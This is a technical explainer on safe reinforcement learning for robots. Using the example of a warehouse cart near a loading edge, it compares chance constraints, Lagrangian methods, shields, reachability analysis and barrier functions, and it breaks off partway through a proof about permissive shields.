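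Control engineers often divide the total risk among the steps. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a division in which the smaller limits must add up to no more than the total. The cart could accept a higher risk at the walkway and almost none elsewhere. This wastes less of the allowance, but an overview of the field, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), notes that the problem becomes intractable if the program must also find the best division. Even the best division doesn't remove the error in Boole's inequality. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) solves the original problem on a small grid of states and compares the result with the substitute, which is visibly more conservative.

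Adding a flag to the state removes the gap. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), the flag starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. If the program assigns a cost of 1 only when the flag drops, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation, which is 0.01 for P and 0.5 for Q. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove the same equality for robots that cannot leave the unsafe states once they have entered them. This applies to the cart because crossing the edge ends the episode, so "at most 0.01 expected crossings" and "at most a 1% chance of crossing" are the same rule.

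With the flag, only the cart's first step on the walkway during the pedestrians' green light counts toward the limit, so the limit gives the cart no reason to drive on once it is there. An engineer who also wants to restrict how long the cart stands there needs a second limit.

Discounting can also distort a probability. Wagener and colleagues use a discounted limit, a weighted average over time horizons in which early violations count most. With *γ* = 0.99, a cart certain to cross the edge at step 500 has a discounted probability of violation of only about 0.7%, so it would pass a 1% limit.

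### A probability needs a period

Suppose that a cart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes 10,000 steps without one is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A cart that is "99.99% safe" per step has about a 63% chance of at least one violation in 10,000 steps, which take less than 17 minutes at ten steps per second. To keep the chance below 1% over an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps, the risk per step must be about 1 in 29 million. The same arithmetic applies to a shield that allows any action whose risk does not exceed a given limit.

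A rule such as "at most a 1% chance of crossing the edge" is therefore incomplete until the engineer specifies whether the 1% applies to one step, one episode, one shift or the whole of training. If the cart trains for 5,000 episodes with a 1% risk in each, the engineer should expect about 50 crossings. For at most a 1% chance of any crossing in all 5,000 episodes, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 500,000. Confirming so small a risk by watching the cart would take about 1.5 million episodes without a crossing, all with an unchanged policy. Nobody could do that, so the engineer needs a model instead.

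A robot that runs indefinitely with a constant risk of failure at each step, however small, will eventually fail, for the same reason that a cart with brake setting B eventually goes over the edge.

### Constraints instead of penalties

Researchers studied limits of this kind before they became popular. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 limit on the probability of failure among the early work. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm for neural-network policies that is designed to keep the policy within the limit after every update. Ray, Achiam and Amodei then proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that researchers adopt constraints as the standard way to express safety in exploration.

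Their first argument is that nobody can calculate the right penalty from the desired level of safety. The fast approach from the first section saves the cart two steps but sends it over the edge once in a hundred runs, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 200. Suppose the manager will accept one crossing in 1,000 runs. An engineer can write that number directly into a constraint, but calculating the 200 requires knowing how much time the risky approach saves, which can be learned only by training the cart. Ray and colleagues warn that too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour and that too large a penalty may stop the robot from learning anything. Researchers still have to guess the right value. For its comparison methods, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the penalty by hand at 1 in one version and at 1,000 in another.

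Many algorithms for constrained problems also use a penalty, but they adjust its weight during training. These Lagrangian methods solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of Vᵣ(π) − λ(V꜀(π) − ξ)

where *Vᵣ* is the expected return, *V꜀* the expected cost and *λ* the weight. While the cost exceeds the threshold, *λ* rises, and when the cost is below the threshold it falls. For the cart, the weight climbs until it passes 200 and the slower approach scores better.

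Ray and colleagues also argue that beyond some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and that a threshold can express this. They expect constraints to carry over between tasks, because a robot that has learned not to hit people needs the same constraint whatever it is building. They consider the objection that a cost function is as easy to get wrong as a reward, so constraints merely move the problem. They reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from human data, and conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes this easier.

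To test the algorithms, they built a set of simulated tasks, which the laboratory released as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). In 18 of the tasks, a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each step with an unsafe interaction costs 1, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Averaged over the 18 tasks, and as a share of the result of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, the results were:

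| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian weight | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian weight | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

TRPO is another standard algorithm. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but gave up most of the return. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues had designed to respect the limit throughout training, exceeded it in nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors. They used three random seeds per task and tuned the settings by hand, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gaps.

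*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with longer training runs, supports the argument against fixed penalties. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with an average limit of 25. At the easiest level, PPO with a fixed penalty and PPO with a Lagrangian weight both met the limit in 88% of the tasks. At the hardest level, the fixed penalty met it in 25% of the tasks and the Lagrangian version in all of them, although the Lagrangian version again failed to reach high rewards. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the Lagrangian version's reward considerably more than relaxing it to 35 raised it.

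### The dispute over average budgets

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode makes sense if each step does a little harm, such as wear on a floor, but it makes less sense for accidents. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that constrained Markov decision processes can permit rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs, as long as the average stays low. It instead requires the robot to avoid every failure state at all times with probability one.

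The cart shows how a program can use up all the violations that an average limit allows. With a limit of one crossing per 1,000 runs, the policy with the highest return takes the risky approach in one run out of ten and so crosses the edge exactly as often as allowed. A slower approach, also available to the cart, would avoid these crossings. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* likewise notes that even an optimal policy may sometimes have to violate a constraint intentionally. Every crossing wrecks a cart, so the point Ray and colleagues invoke, beyond which extra safety no longer matters, does not exist here.

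Oh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their requirement is a limiting case of the constrained problem, with a budget of exactly zero. If costs are never negative and their average is zero, the probability that a run has any cost is zero. The disagreement is mainly about whether zero is a realistic threshold. Tomilin and colleagues think that depends on the application. They say that controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error, but that perfect safety is sometimes unattainable for a vehicle with limited sensors driving among unpredictable pedestrians. Oh and colleagues' guarantee covers disturbances within known bounds. A brake failure outside those bounds can still send the cart over the edge, so the engineer still accepts some risk, but through the model's assumptions rather than the rule.

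Wachi and colleagues say that the choice depends on the application, and that limits that must hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward. A sensible rule for the cart could combine the two kinds. It could allow a small average number of late steps on an empty walkway and require the cart to stay short of the edge in every run in which the brakes work as specified.

### Violations during training

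All seven formulas describe a single policy *π*, but a learning robot goes through many policies, and limiting the last one does not protect anyone from the earlier ones. Wachi and colleagues found that algorithms with guarantees during training typically use a per-step limit that must hold with probability one, while those that aim for safety only after training usually limit a total over many steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) consider methods unsuitable for training on real robots if they often violate their constraints while learning. They require every state in every run of every policy to satisfy the constraint, and their method for achieving this requires knowledge of the robot's dynamics.

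Final scores don't show whether an algorithm exceeded its safety budget earlier in training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four constrained algorithms exceeded the budget during training on the easiest level. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit, all four were within the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of these, P3O, overshot by more than the full budget on average. P3O also exceeded the budget most during training in seven of the eight tasks, yet across all levels it most often achieved the highest reward among safe policies. In two navigation tasks, all four algorithms exceeded the budget noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before they can avoid it.

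An algorithm designed to meet a stricter limit does not necessarily meet a looser one. Tomilin and colleagues also tested a version of Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state and aims to stay within that budget in every run. It met the average limit in only 38% of the tasks at the easiest level and 12% at the hardest.

Oh and colleagues compared CPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. In their test, the only information SAC received about safety was that a violation ended the episode. In a task where a simulated car must drive to a goal, CPO had more violations than SAC in the same number of steps, but it had fewer in a task of driving in circles. CPO also learned much more slowly, so part of the difference may come from the time it spent with a poor policy.

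Violations can continue after the robot has learned the task. Most algorithms tested in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had difficulty finding a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. The cart could have this problem at a Lagrangian weight of 200. When the weight is slightly above 200, the cart drives cautiously, so the weight falls until it is slightly below 200 and the cart takes the risky approach again.

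Some measures of training violations rely on averages. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training rounds in which the average cost per episode exceeds the limit, but leaves out the first 30% of training, when the robot has learned least. A round in which policy P left the cart on the walkway for five seconds in one of 100 episodes would count as safe under the average limit of 0.5 forbidden steps. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every violation from the start and reports the point in training by which 90% of them had occurred. This count is more useful at a loading edge, where each violation may wreck a cart.

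## From forbidden states to permitted actions

A rule such as "never cross the edge" forbids states, but a shield has to allow or block actions. The simplest shield would predict the state each action leads to and block the action if that state is forbidden. This check comes too late for the cart, because by the time the shield finds an action that leads to a forbidden state, every action leads to one. The shield would allow the coasting step from the earlier example, which takes the cart from 1.1 m to 0.9 m at 2 m/s. Full braking from that point gives readings of 0.71, 0.54, 0.39, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.06 m, and the cart goes over the edge during the next step at about 0.6 m/s.

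*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. The trace alone can't show when it has to start slowing down. A log that ends with the cart at 0.9 m and 2 m/s is not a bad prefix, because only a model of the brakes can rule out the cart stopping instantly.

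### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the robot, starting there, can obey the rule forever, whatever its surroundings do. The set of all recoverable states is the largest safe set. Game theorists call it the winning region, and control engineers call it the maximal controlled-invariant set.

With brakes of 2 m/s², the cart stops from speed *v* within *v*²/4 metres, and no other action stops it sooner. Its largest safe set is therefore

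d ≥ v²/4

At top speed the cart needs 1 m, at 1 m/s it needs 25 cm, and at 0.5 m/s about 6 cm. (If *d* is exactly *v*²/4, the cart stops level with the edge, which counts as safe here.)

The shield can now allow an action if the next state lies in this set. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the edge and moving at 1.2 m/s:

| Action | Next d (m) | Next v (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Allowed? |
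|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Coast | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Accelerate | 0.375 | 1.3 | 0.4225 | No |

If the cart coasts, only braking passes the test at the next step, and the cart comes to rest 2 cm from the edge.

This shield would have prevented the falls that three random actions in a row caused in the first section. If the first two actions are coasting, the shield allows them, which takes the cart from 1.5 m to 1.1 m, and then replaces the third with braking. The cart misses the station but stops 10 cm from the edge, so it doesn't need replacing.

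The same calculation shows another fault in the rule "never come within 1.2 m of the edge". The engineer chose 1.2 m to leave room for stopping, but a shield that enforces the rule adds the stopping distance again. The recoverable states are now those with *d* − 1.2 ≥ *v*²/4, so at top speed the cart has to start braking 2.2 m from the edge. If a shield plans ahead, the forbidden states should be only the harmful ones.

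### Finding the set by deletion

For most robots, nobody can write down a formula as simple as *v*²/4. If the model has finitely many states, a program can find the largest safe set by deletion:

1. Start with all states that the rule does not forbid.
2. Delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

A coarser version of the cart shows the algorithm at work. Divide the floor into cells and let the speed be a whole number of cells per step, up to 4. At each step the cart lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and then moves forward that many cells. The state consists of the speed and the number of free cells between the cart and the edge. The numbers in this table give the round in which the program deletes each state:

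| Free cells | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | stays | stays | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | stays | stays | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | stays | stays | stays | 2 |
| 4 | stays | stays | stays | 2 |
| 5 | stays | stays | stays | 3 |
| 6 or more | stays | stays | stays | stays |

In round 1, the program deletes the six states from which the cart immediately goes over the edge even if it brakes. Braking at speed 4 with five free cells leads to speed 3 with two free cells. The program deletes that second state in round 2, so it deletes the first in round 3. It finds nothing to delete in round 4 and stops.

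The word "certain" in step 2 matters when the surroundings can interfere. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a drone that flies from cell to cell while the wind may push it off course. In one cell, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can turn either move into a collision with a building. The program deletes this cell even if both moves usually succeed. Researchers call the problem a safety game because the program in effect treats the wind as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. With suitable bookkeeping, the time to solve it grows only in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

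Sometimes the program deletes every state. A person can walk up to a robot and corner it, so under the rule "stay 0.5 m from people", every state near people may be unrecoverable, which leaves no action for a shield to permit. According to the same article, the practical remedy is to weaken the requirement if possible. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often weaken it to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count violations that others cause and the robot cannot avoid.

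Control theorists used this method long before anyone applied it to learning robots. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied supervisors for processes made up of separate events. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, much as a monitor can block a motor command but not a person walking. They reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge characterised that set as the largest fixed point of an operation, which is the largest set the operation leaves unchanged. When finite automata can describe the rules and processes, repeating the operation finitely many times produces this set.

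### Why a least restrictive rule exists

A set of permitted states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some action is certain to keep the robot in the set. The union of any number of controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, because each state in the union belongs to one of the original sets, and the action that keeps the robot in that set also keeps it in the union. The union of all controlled-invariant sets is therefore the largest one.

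This union contains exactly the recoverable states. From any state in the union, the robot can always choose an action that keeps it there. Conversely, if the robot can obey the rule forever from some state, its first action must lead only to states from which it can still do so. The recoverable states therefore form a controlled-invariant set.

The deletion algorithm ends with this set. It never deletes a member of a controlled-invariant set, because such a state always has an action that leads to other members, which have not been deleted either. The states left at the end form a controlled-invariant set, since otherwise the algorithm would have run another round of deletions.

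The least restrictive rule then allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a recoverable state. A robot that starts in the largest safe set and follows this rule never leaves the set. No sound rule can allow more, because any other action might lead to a state from which the surroundings can force a violation. Oh and colleagues call a shield perfect if it leaves every action this rule allows unchanged and replaces every other action with an allowed one.

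A liveness property such as "eventually dock" may have no least restrictive rule. Suppose the cart is ready and can either wait or dock. "Wait at most once, then dock" guarantees that it docks, and so does the same rule with a limit of a thousand waits or any other number. A rule that allowed everything these rules allow would always have to permit one more wait, so it would also permit waiting forever without docking. Safety properties don't have this problem, because any run that violates one does so at a specific step, and none of the combined rules would have allowed that step.

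Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved that this difficulty is general. They studied parity games, which can express any mixture of safety and liveness that a finite automaton can describe. If such a game has a most permissive winning strategy, relabeling its states can turn it into a safety game with the same most permissive strategy. That strategy is to stay in the winning region. "Dock within 20 seconds" is a safety property, so it does have a least restrictive rule, provided the state includes the time remaining.

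For other objectives, Bernet and colleagues settle for a strategy that allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy would, where "memoryless" means looking only at the present state. They find this permissive strategy by adding counters that limit how often a run may pass through undesirable states without reaching a better one. This turns the problem back into a safety game, although the new game may be exponentially larger.

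*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead compares strategies by the average number or weight of the transitions they block. Finding a most permissive strategy by this measure is in both NP and coNP, so a short certificate can confirm either answer to the corresponding yes-or-no question. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler approach, which is to block only states from which the goal cannot be reached. A drone carrying a parcel, for example, must not drain the battery it needs for the trip. The shield then relies on the learner to make progress, which an *ε*-greedy learner can do because it keeps trying random actions.

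### Shields from a formula and an abstract model

Alshiekh and colleagues gave a procedure for building a shield from a temporal-logic formula. A program translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The engineer supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes what the surroundings might do. It can be coarse, but it must include everything that can happen. The program combines the two automata into a safety game whose states are pairs, one state from each, and finds the winning region. During the run, the shield keeps track of the current pair and allows an action if the next pair is in that region.

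The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The safety automaton tracks how recently the valve has moved, and the abstraction has one state for each litre of water. The game that combines the two has 602 states.

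The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. This threshold, which does not appear in the formula, follows from the three-second rule, because an open valve can add 6 litres before the shield may close it again. The procedure turns a rule about valve movements and two limits on the water level into a test for each action.

Krasowski and colleagues group the ways a shield can apply the result into masking, replacement and projection. If the cart's policy would accelerate at 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, a masking shield restricts its choices to braking and coasting. A replacement shield substitutes a safe action of its own, such as braking, and a projection shield substitutes the permitted action closest to accelerating, which is coasting. All three keep the cart on the floor, but they affect learning differently.

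The main difficulty is the size of the game, which grows with the product of the two automata. It therefore helps to leave anything irrelevant to safety out of the abstraction. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels, and building the shield took two seconds. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

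### Shields with a risk threshold

A worst-case model can leave the robot with nothing useful to do. If the cart's brakes can fail at any time in the model, they can also fail at every attempt, so the deletion algorithm removes every state in which the cart is moving. The shield then keeps the cart parked, even if the real brakes fail only once in a million stops.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action, a program calculates the lowest possible risk of reaching a forbidden state, assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows the action if

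δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

The threshold *δ* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield stricter. With *δ* = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with *δ* = 0.5 it also allows actions with up to twice their risk, and with *δ* = 0 it blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because an absolute one can leave no action at all, for example if the limit is 1% and even the safest action has a risk of 3%. But if the safest action has no risk, any *δ* above 0 blocks every action that carries risk, however small.

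*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the absolute version, which allows an action if the lowest possible risk over the next *h* steps is at most *ε*. An example in the article shows that this does not limit the risk of the whole run. At each of four steps, the robot chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The risk limit over the four steps is 0.1. The shield allows B at the first step because the robot could choose A from then on. The same reasoning allows B at every later step, so a policy that always chooses B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked past risks could prevent this, but the article describes such shields as conservative and hard to compute.

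Both versions usually look only a limited number of steps ahead, because over an endless run the probability of a violation is often 1. If this horizon is too short, the program can miss a danger. Suppose it looks three steps ahead while the cart is 0.7 m from the edge and moving at 2 m/s. After three steps of braking, the cart is still 0.19 m short of the edge, so the program finds no risk, even though the cart is then moving at 1.4 m/s and needs 0.49 m to stop.

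Jansen and colleagues encountered this problem in Pac-Man, an arcade game where the player must avoid ghosts in a maze. Their shield looked ten steps ahead, too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. The shielded learner won 7% of its games against three ghosts and none against four, though it scored better than a learner without a shield.

Using probabilities also requires more computation. A full model of one of their mazes has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because it records which dots Pac-Man has eaten. The dots don't affect safety, and without them about 10¹² states remain. Jansen and colleagues divided this model into many smaller ones and calculated the risk from each ghost separately. Even so, the shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute on a single processor core. They estimated the probabilities by watching the ghosts in smaller mazes,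 so the calculated risks are estimates too.

### Reachability analysis

Position and speed vary continuously on a real robot, so there is no finite list of states to delete. Reachability analysis handles this by assigning each state a value *V*. It is the smallest safety margin that will occur from now on if the robot acts as safely as possible and its surroundings do their worst. For the cart, the margin is its distance from the edge. The worst margin is either the present one or one still to come, so

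V(s) = min( margin(s), max over a of min over s′ of V(s′) )

where *s′* ranges over the states that action *a* might lead to. A state is recoverable exactly when *V*(*s*) is at least 0. The cart's smallest margin, if it brakes at once, is its distance from the edge when it comes to rest, so *V* = *d* − *v*²/4, and the condition *V* ≥ 0 gives the same set as before.

Oh and colleagues describe filters of this type, which solve the equation in advance and then stop the robot from leaving the set. The filter needs little computation during the run, but solving the equation is difficult. A program usually does this on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each quantity, the cart's two quantities give 10,000 points, but a robot described by six needs 10¹². Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate *V* for robots that walk or manipulate objects, and for high-speed car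 racing. A positive value from the network does not prove that a state is recoverable unless someone can bound the network's error.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function assigns each state a number *h* that is at least 0 inside some safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − g) × h(now)

where *g* is greater than 0 and at most 1. If *h* starts at 0 or above, it can never become negative under this condition. The number *g* is the largest share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step.

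For the cart, *h* = *d* − *v*²/4 is a suitable choice. Braking leaves *h* unchanged, so the filter always allows it. Coasting from 0.5 m at 1.2 m/s reduces *h* from 0.14 to 0.02. With *g* = 1, the least restrictive setting, *h* only has to stay at or above 0, so the filter allows coasting. With *g* = 0.5, *h* must stay at or above 0.07, so the filter blocks coasting.

A smaller *g* makes the cart slow down earlier and approach the boundary more gradually. This leaves more room if the brakes are weaker than expected, but rules out some useful driving. On the ideal approach to the station, the last coasting step takes the cart from 1.7 m to 1.5 m at top speed, and *h* falls from 0.7 to 0.5. With *g* = 0.25, the filter requires *h* to be at least 0.525 after this step, so it blocks the step even though the cart would have stopped half a metre from the edge.

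The calculation at each step is fairly small. Oh and colleagues describe it as an optimisation that the filter repeats in every control cycle. Finding *h* is the hard part, because every state with *h* ≥ 0 must have at least one action that meets the condition. The more obvious choice, *h* = *d*, fails this requirement because at 0.1 m and 2 m/s *h* is positive, but the cart travels 0.19 m in the next step even under full braking. The value function from reachability analysis always qualifies, since the safest action never lowers it, but an engineer who could compute it would already have the largest safe set. In practice, engineers often start from a smaller set known to be safe.

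### Testing a braking plan at each step

Another method avoids calculating a set for the whole state space. At each step, a program simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, such as full braking. It allows the action if the robot obeys the rule throughout the simulation and ends in a state where it can remain safe, which for the cart means standing still. If the test fails, the robot follows the rest of the plan that passed at the previous step. Krasowski and colleagues describe the general form, in which the program calculates all the states the robot might reach under the plan and checks that the last of them lie in a safe terminal set. Control engineers call such programs model predictive safety filters, and some versions search for a suitable plan instead of using a fixed one.

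For the cart, the program simulates at most 11 steps, one for the proposed action and up to ten for braking, and can finish well within a tenth of a second. A robot with many joints in a crowded room needs a much longer calculation, which still has to finish before the next action is due.

The actions this test allows depend on the backup plan. Full braking is the cart's safest option, so testing it allows the same actions as the exact set. If the engineer instead chooses to brake at 1 m/s² to protect the load, the cart needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, or 2 m at top speed. The program then rejects the ideal approach, in which the cart is still at full speed 1.5 m from the edge. Similarly, a program that tests only braking will reject actions that leave a robot too little room to stop, even if it could still steer around the obstacle.

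### Safe actions that the check rejects

In most of these methods, the program replaces an exact calculation with an approximation. If it has to guarantee safety, it may reject safe actions but must never approve unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues describe the verified-safe actions as a subset of the truly safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. The program typically calculates a set of next states that is larger than necessary, so that it contains the real one as long as the model is right. It approves the action if every state in this set is safe.

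Small approximations can add up. Suppose the deletion algorithm stores the cart's distance from the edge in cells of 10 cm. After each step, the program knows only which cell the cart is in and has to assume that it is at the end nearest the edge. Even if the cart moves just 1 cm, it may have entered the next cell, so the program counts 10 cm. These errors accumulate over the steps of braking:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance the cart needs (m) | Distance the program requires (m) |
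|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

At 0.5 m from the edge and 1.2 m/s, the cart could safely coast for another step, but the program already classifies its current state as unsafe. The ideal approach to the station only just passes, because the cart is still at top speed 1.5 m from the edge. With 1 cm cells, the program would require exactly the distances the cart needs at these speeds, but it would have to store and check ten times as many cells.

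A cautious approximation of the recoverable states works as a shield's safe set only if it is itself controlled-invariant. The set of states with *d* ≥ 1.2, for example, contains only recoverable states but fails this requirement. At 1.2 m and 2 m/s, every action takes the cart out of the set, so the shield would have no action to allow. Krasowski and colleagues' definition requires that every state a verified-safe action might lead to has a verified-safe action of its own.

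A shield that cannot observe the full state can also block safe actions, because it has to reject any action that would be unsafe in even one of the states the robot might be in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding a policy under these conditions is hard and sometimes undecidable, and that researchers therefore settle for shields that allow only some of the safe actions.

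Even a shield with a proof of minimal interference can reject safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and the observations so far, a violation would then be possible whatever the learner did, but the real environment may be different. With about 3 litres left in the tank, their shield does not allow the valve to close, because water might flow out for the next three seconds. Closing the valve is harmless if nobody is drawing hot water, but the abstraction contains no information about whether anyone is.

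## What an over-strict rule costs the learner

Whether a shield harms the robot's learning by rejecting safe actions depends largely on which actions it rejects. One over-strict rule can make the cart's task impossible, another delays docking by a few hundredths of a second, and a third leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Measuring strictness

Write safe(*s*) for the set of truly safe actions in state *s*, which are those certain to lead to a recoverable state. Write R₁(*s*) and R₂(*s*) for the actions that two sound rules allow there. R₁ is stricter than R₂ if

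R₁(s) ⊆ R₂(s) for every state s

and R₁ allows fewer actions in at least one state. Many pairs of rules have no such order. "Never come within 1.2 m of the edge" and "never exceed 0.5 m/s or come within 10 cm of the edge" each forbid something that the other allows.

To put a number on strictness, an engineer can calculate the share of truly safe actions that a rule blocks:

1 − |R(s)| / |safe(s)|

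When the cart is 0.5 m from the edge and moving at 1.2 m/s, its safe actions are braking and coasting. The barrier function with *g* = 0.5 blocks coasting, which is 50% of the safe actions. The deletion algorithm with 10 cm cells already classifies this state as unsafe, so it blocks 100% of them.

A figure for the whole rule needs an average over states, and the choice of states can decide the result. Take a shield that enforces "never come within 1.2 m" and therefore excludes every state from which the cart cannot stop before that line. If all distances and all speeds up to 2 m/s count equally, the shares are:

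| Stretch of floor counted | Recoverable states that the rule excludes |
|---|---|
| Last 2 m | 71% |
| Last 5 m | 26% |
| Last 50 m | 2.4% |

The cart cannot dock in any of these cases, so a rule that excludes 2.4% of the safe states can still make the task impossible.

Another measure is the intervention rate, the share of steps in which the shield changes the proposed action. It is easy to log, and Krasowski and colleagues used it in their experiments, but it depends on the policy as much as on the rule. For example, a cart that no longer attempts to dock and stays parked 3 m from the edge has an intervention rate of zero.

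The most informative measure is the loss of return, which is the best return of any safe policy minus the best return that the rule allows. An engineer can work this out by hand for the cart, but for most robots nobody knows the best safe return before training, and often not afterwards either.

### A keep-out distance that ignores speed

A rule that mentions only distance has to be wide enough for the fastest approach. At lower speeds most of the 1.2 m is unnecessary:

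| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed, including one step (m) | Surplus in a 1.2 m rule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.17 |

The keep-out rule makes docking impossible, but the speed-dependent rule *d* ≥ *v*²/4 prevents the same falls and lets the cart dock at any sensible speed. To use it, the engineer needs one more sensor reading and some knowledge of the brakes.

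Rewriting the keep-out distance as a command makes matters worse in a less obvious way. Suppose the shield commands full braking whenever *d* is below 1.2 m. A cart that approaches at 0.5 m/s gets a reading of, say, 1.19 m, brakes, and stops about 1.13 m from the edge, where the shield keeps commanding the brakes. A cart that coasts at 1.6 m/s from 1.30 m to 1.14 m also has to brake, but it stops exactly at the station. Under this rule, the cart can dock only by entering the last 1.2 m at roughly 1.5 to 1.7 m/s, so a program that maximises return will learn to approach the edge fast.

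A rule can also keep the robot out of places that the rule itself allows. If the cart has to stay 0.6 m from every shelf, it cannot enter an aisle 1 m wide, so it cannot reach any part of the warehouse that only this aisle leads to. It also collects no data there, including data that might show the rule is too strict.

Other over-strict rules remove only the best behaviour. The shield that tests a gentle braking plan of 1 m/s² rejects the ideal approach, but the cart can still slow down gradually from 2 m to 1 m, where its speed is about 1.4 m/s, and then brake fully to the station. From the 2 m mark this takes 1.29 seconds instead of 1.25, a delay of less than one time step. The shield with 10 cm cells delays the cart even less, because the ideal approach passes through none of the many safe states it rejects.

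### A theorem on permissive shields

Oh and colleagues argue against what they describe as a common belief, that enforcing hard safety limits during training lowers the performance a robot can finally reach. They treat the shield as part of the robot's surroundings. When the policy proposes action *a* in state *s*, the shield turns it into φ(*s*, *a*), and the robot receives the reward and next state that follow from φ(*s*, *a*). The learning program is therefore solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which every action is safe.

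Apart from some technical conditions on the sets and functions involved, the theorem has these premises:

- The shield is perfect, so it corrects every unsafe action and changes no others.
- Every training episode starts in a recoverable state.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the shield do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm is one that converges on ordinary problems of this kind, and the conditions for its convergence, such as trying everything often enough, still hold with the shield in place.

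It follows that the robot never leaves the largest safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses, and that the algorithm still converges. It also follows that if the learned policy's return is within *ε* of the best return in the shielded problem, the policy and shield together achieve a return within *ε* of that of the best policy that never breaks the rule.

The last conclusion is the surprising one, and its proof is short. The best achievable return *V* in the shielded problem satisfies

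V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where *s′* is the state that follows φ(*s*, *a*). For the best safe policy without a shield, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

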